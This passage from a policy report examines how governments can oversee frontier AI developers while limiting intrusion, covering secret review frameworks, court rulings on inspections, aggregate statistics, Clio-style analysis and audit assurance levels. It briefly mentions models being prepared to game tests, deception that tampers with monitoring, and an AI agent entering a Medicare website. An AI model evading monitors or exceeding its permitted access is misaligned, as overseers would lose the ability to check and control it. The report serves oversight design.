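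*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said the briefing for companies had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", though both terms help determine which models the government's AI review framework covers. De Mooy argues that developers should be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether officials will want to review it, and that officials who restrict a model should explain why in writing and allow an appeal to another authority. About 100 organisations had early access to advanced models by August, but the government had published no criteria for choosing them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, so the largest companies know rules that their smaller rivals have to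 guess.

The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026), it alleged that the administration had already retaliated against AI companies that refused some uses of their technology. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) showed that the government first released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full, including the seven-page framework. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) found no court ruling on whether the government was entitled to withhold them.

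Most of those 30 records were messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. The government withheld them partly because it had drawn up the lists of partners from the companies' confidential customer lists. Rules that protect companies' secrets can therefore prevent the public from checking how officials treat those companies.

Some of this secrecy has a reasonable security justification. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticises the order but accepts that classifying a test stops adversaries from learning which attack methods the government can detect. A developer that knew the exact questions could also train its model to do well or badly on them. In its letter of 30 October to Protect Democracy, the government wrote that unauthorised disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

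The argument for secrecy is much stronger for the test questions than for time limits or a right of appeal. De Mooy points to export controls, under which the government has published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware for decades while keeping its assessment methods classified. A columnist at Semafor suspected that officials did not yet have much of a method to hide. If so, publishing the procedure would reveal little and might attract useful criticism.

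The framework covers only cyber capabilities, so even narrow monitoring does not prevent arbitrary decisions if officials keep the target secret. Broad collection makes the problem worse by giving officials more material to use against a company they dislike.

### What US law lets officials demand

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches of businesses as well as homes. In 1967, the Supreme Court held in *Camara v. Municipal Court* and *See v. City of Seattle* that inspectors generally need a warrant if an owner refuses to let them in. A judge can approve the visit without evidence of a violation in that particular building if the visit is part of a reasonable programme, such as inspecting the buildings that have gone longest without a check. Random spot checks on AI developers could probably meet this standard.

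Inspectors sometimes need no warrant in "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the US Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections of vehicle junkyards because the law limited their time, place and scope. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it declined to add hotels to the four industries it had recognised as closely regulated: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. It also held that a hotel must have a chance to challenge a demand for its guest register before the city punishes it for refusing. AI development would not obviously qualify as a fifth industry, so a law giving inspectors access should probably let developers quickly challenge a demand before a judge or another neutral official.

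*United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) gives the government more latitude when it demands records in writing. An agency may ask for records just to confirm that a company is obeying the law, provided the agency has authority over the subject, the demand is reasonably definite, and the records are relevant. Officials can therefore collect information without suspecting anyone, but a demand for all of Norwell's records would be vulnerable to legal challenge. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected the argument that nearly every American's telephone records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations.

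The Constitution also protects trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned test data a pesticide maker had given the government, the Supreme Court held that publishing the data could be a taking requiring compensation if the government had promised confidentiality. A company that submitted data knowing the government might disclose it had no such claim. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. Both cases concerned disclosure outside the agency, and a confidential report to a regulator is much easier to defend. Federal employees who leak trade secrets can also face prosecution.

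Users have separate protection. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court held that investigators need a warrant to obtain emails from the company that stores them. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended similar protection to records of a mobile phone's location over a long period. Conversations with an AI model can be at least as revealing, so officials who demanded them in bulk would risk losing in court. US employees have a weaker claim because their company usually controls their work accounts and can hand over the messages itself.

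### European limits

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who handles personal data, including most regulators, to have a specific purpose, collect no more than that purpose needs, and delete the data when they no longer need it. In *SS v. Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (2022), Latvia's tax authority wanted a website to send it details of every car advertisement each month, including sellers' telephone numbers. The EU's Court of Justice allowed such requests only for data necessary for a specific purpose, and over a period no longer than strictly necessary. A regulator that wanted a permanent feed of AI users' conversations in case they proved useful would struggle to meet this test.

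The court has been even stricter about bulk data on communications. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU law that required telephone and internet companies to keep records on almost everyone. Later rulings allowed general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security. These cases do not directly cover AI developers, but they suggest how the court would view a law that required developers to keep every conversation for officials.

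European law gives employees more protection than US law. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, found that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of a man whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. The Romanian courts had not properly examined whether his employer had warned him about the extent of the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method.

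European law also limits how far a search can expand to new subjects. In 2011 EU competition officials searched the offices of the railway company Deutsche Bahn for evidence about electricity prices. The European Commission had told them beforehand about a separate suspicion, and they found documents about that too. In *Deutsche Bahn v. Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice cancelled the later inspections that relied on this discovery. Inspectors may follow up evidence they find by chance, but they may not use one investigation as cover for another. Open-ended searches of an AI developer's offices would be hard to reconcile with this rule. Under the AI Act, authorities must similarly request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers.

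None of these personal-data rules applies to properly anonymous figures, such as the share of training-system changes that experts review.

### Collecting, sharing and keeping less

Minimisation means rules that limit what officials collect, who sees it, how long they keep it and what they use it for. Each limit reduces the warning officials get, some more than others.

Limiting how officials can use the records has the smallest downside. If the law barred them from using AI safety records in immigration or tax cases, they would still get almost as much warning about AI risks, and staff might speak more freely. The main exception would be a fact that revealed some other serious crime.

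Limiting who sees the information has a larger drawback. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending cybersecurity reports to cybersecurity agencies and biological risks to biosecurity agencies, instead of sending everything to one body. Details of how companies train their models would go only to government, while information about risks and safeguards would also go to outside experts and to other developers that contribute reports. A thief who broke into one agency would then get only part of the material. But the agencies might fail to connect related information, as happened in 2001, when US agencies held separate leads that nobody put together. A small team allowed to question every agency could reduce this danger without keeping copies of all the files.

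Deleting old records makes past events harder to investigate, though much less so if the company must preserve the originals.

Collecting less information can also make it harder to respond to a breach. The chemical security agency had no authority to collect contact details for the people it vetted, which left less for an intruder to find. But after the breach, the agency could not warn those people itself and had to ask the chemical plants to do it.

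### Statistics instead of records

Officials can ask a developer for totals and percentages instead of the underlying records. This protects users and employees well if the groups are large. If a Norwell team has only two reviewers, officials can learn a great deal about both of them from a figure for that team.

Averages can also hide dangerous gaps. Suppose Norwell makes 1,000 changes to its training system in a month and experts review 900 of them, so the official receives a reassuring figure of 90%. If the other 100 are spread across minor tools, there may be little to worry about. But if they all affect the software that monitors the model, Norwell has stopped checking one of its main safeguards. A separate figure for high-risk changes would solve this without exposing anyone, although somebody must first decide which changes are high-risk.

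Companies can protect individuals further by adding small random errors to each total, a method known as differential privacy. If the errors average two in either direction, an official would easily notice a rise from 10,000 to 12,000 conversations on a subject, but could not distinguish one attempt to build a weapon from none. These totals are therefore useful for following trends but unreliable for finding rare events, so developers should report serious incidents individually, with the names removed.

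### Reading documents at the company

An examiner can also read sensitive documents in the developer's offices and leave without copies. Brundage and colleagues describe several versions, including monitored laptops, on-site work under a confidentiality agreement, and "clean rooms", which companies use to let a potential buyer examine their secrets before a merger. Only a few named people see the material. This largely removes the need for a central store of sensitive documents, but it protects employees' privacy much less, since a stranger still reads their messages.

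Officials get less warning of danger when examiners cannot take documents away. Examiners will find it harder to compare nine companies, or to check an old document when a new fact makes it important. The company may also notice which files they open and work out what officials suspect. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to run their tests in environments the company cannot observe, partly so that it cannot prepare its models for the tests.

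Examiners could keep short notes on each company in a common format, recording details such as how many experts approve a high-risk change and who can overrule them. These notes would let examiners compare companies and would be far less valuable to a thief than the documents themselves. However, they would leave out details that seemed unimportant when the notes were written.

### Software that reads so that people need not

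Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024, shows how a developer can study millions of conversations without having staff read them. It works in four steps:

1. An AI model notes the main features of each conversation, such as its topic and language.
2. Software groups similar conversations together.
3. The model writes a title and description for each group, leaving out private details. The system discards groups that involve too few users.
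4. The model arranges the groups into broader categories, which an analyst can browse.

Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew, and reported that the system recovered the pattern of topics with about 94% accuracy. Clio also helped staff find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. Examining conversations one by one had missed the network because no single conversation looked especially suspicious, but it showed up in a broad view of usage. To remove the accounts, however, someone had to be able to trace a group of conversations back to the accounts behind it.

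The main drawback of discarding small groups is that it can hide rare events. It protects a person with an unusual illness, but it can also hide the only person asking how to spread a disease. It could also have hidden the single OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare website. Developers need separate filters for such cases, and those filters would raise false alarms about innocent people. Developers have less reason to discard small groups when the agents work inside a company, because many of those agents' logs contain no user's conversation. A Clio-like system could show officials unusual behaviour by Norwell's agents with little loss of privacy, though Norwell would still want to protect its methods.

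Another technique lets two parties analyse data together without showing it to each other. An evaluator can run a test inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip, without seeing the model's weights or revealing the test to the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but so far only with small systems that were not in commercial use. The method protects secrets very well, but the evaluator learns only the answers to questions they thought to ask, while a person reading the same records might notice something they had not thought to look for.

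### Auditors who report conclusions

A government can rely on an independent auditor to examine a company's documents and report the conclusions, instead of collecting the documents itself. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for rating how far readers can trust an audit.

| Level | What auditors get | What they can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
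| 1 | A few weeks with one system and limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months of access, with internal documents and staff interviews | Careless practice and selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
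| 3 | Years of access and authority to examine anything of concern | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks by several teams that assume the company may be lying | Deliberate deception, including hidden systems | New methods of evasion and compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |

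The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 its authors thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. They describe the costs as very uncertain.

A level 1 audit of the model that Norwell sells could be accurate and still reveal nothing about the unreleased successor. At level 2, auditors might notice the fall in human review if they happened to sample it. At level 3, they should see the fall as it happened, but they would also have continuous access to staff communications about safety and security. Audits at the higher levels therefore move much of the intrusion from officials to auditors. That is still an improvement if auditors cannot use what they read for other government purposes, and if a hacker would have to attack several audit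 firms instead of one agency.

Officials who receive only an auditor's summary cannot interpret the evidence themselves. A minor security lapse would look much more serious to them if they knew, as the auditor might not, that a foreign intelligence service had been trying to recruit Norwell's staff. A summary can also leave out an odd detail, and a disagreement over redactions can delay it. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Requiring auditors to tell officials immediately about a short list of findings, such as a secret training run, would avoid much of the delay.

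Companies might refuse to show auditors their most sensitive material. The paper proposes an approach from financial auditing, in which an auditor should assume the worst if a company withholds something without a good reason, and report accordingly. Companies would then have a reason to negotiate a secure way of showing the material.

### Where privacy and warning conflict

Privacy and effectiveness do not always conflict. Deleting the vetting records from a lapsed programme would have made people safer without weakening any warning. Banning unrelated uses of the information can encourage staff to talk, and a report without thousands of private messages is easier to read. Even an official who cared only about effectiveness would adopt some of these protections.

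The conflict between monitoring and privacy is real when the only sign of danger is in a private record. For example, one user may be planning an attack, or two managers may agree in messages to hide a test result. Statistics will not reveal either case, and Clio's limits on small groups may hide the user. An auditor could find the managers' messages only by reading other people's as well.

Officials can limit the intrusion by opening private records in stages. They could begin with statistics and incident reports, question staff if a figure looked wrong, and ask a judge for particular messages if the answers did not explain it. Officials would never read the messages of most employees and nearly all users. But, as with ARI's triggers for extra examinations, they would not reach the later stages if a danger did not show up in the early ones. Routine reading of private messages might catch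 such a danger, but it would mean reading a great many innocent ones, and nobody yet knows how often such a danger would occur.
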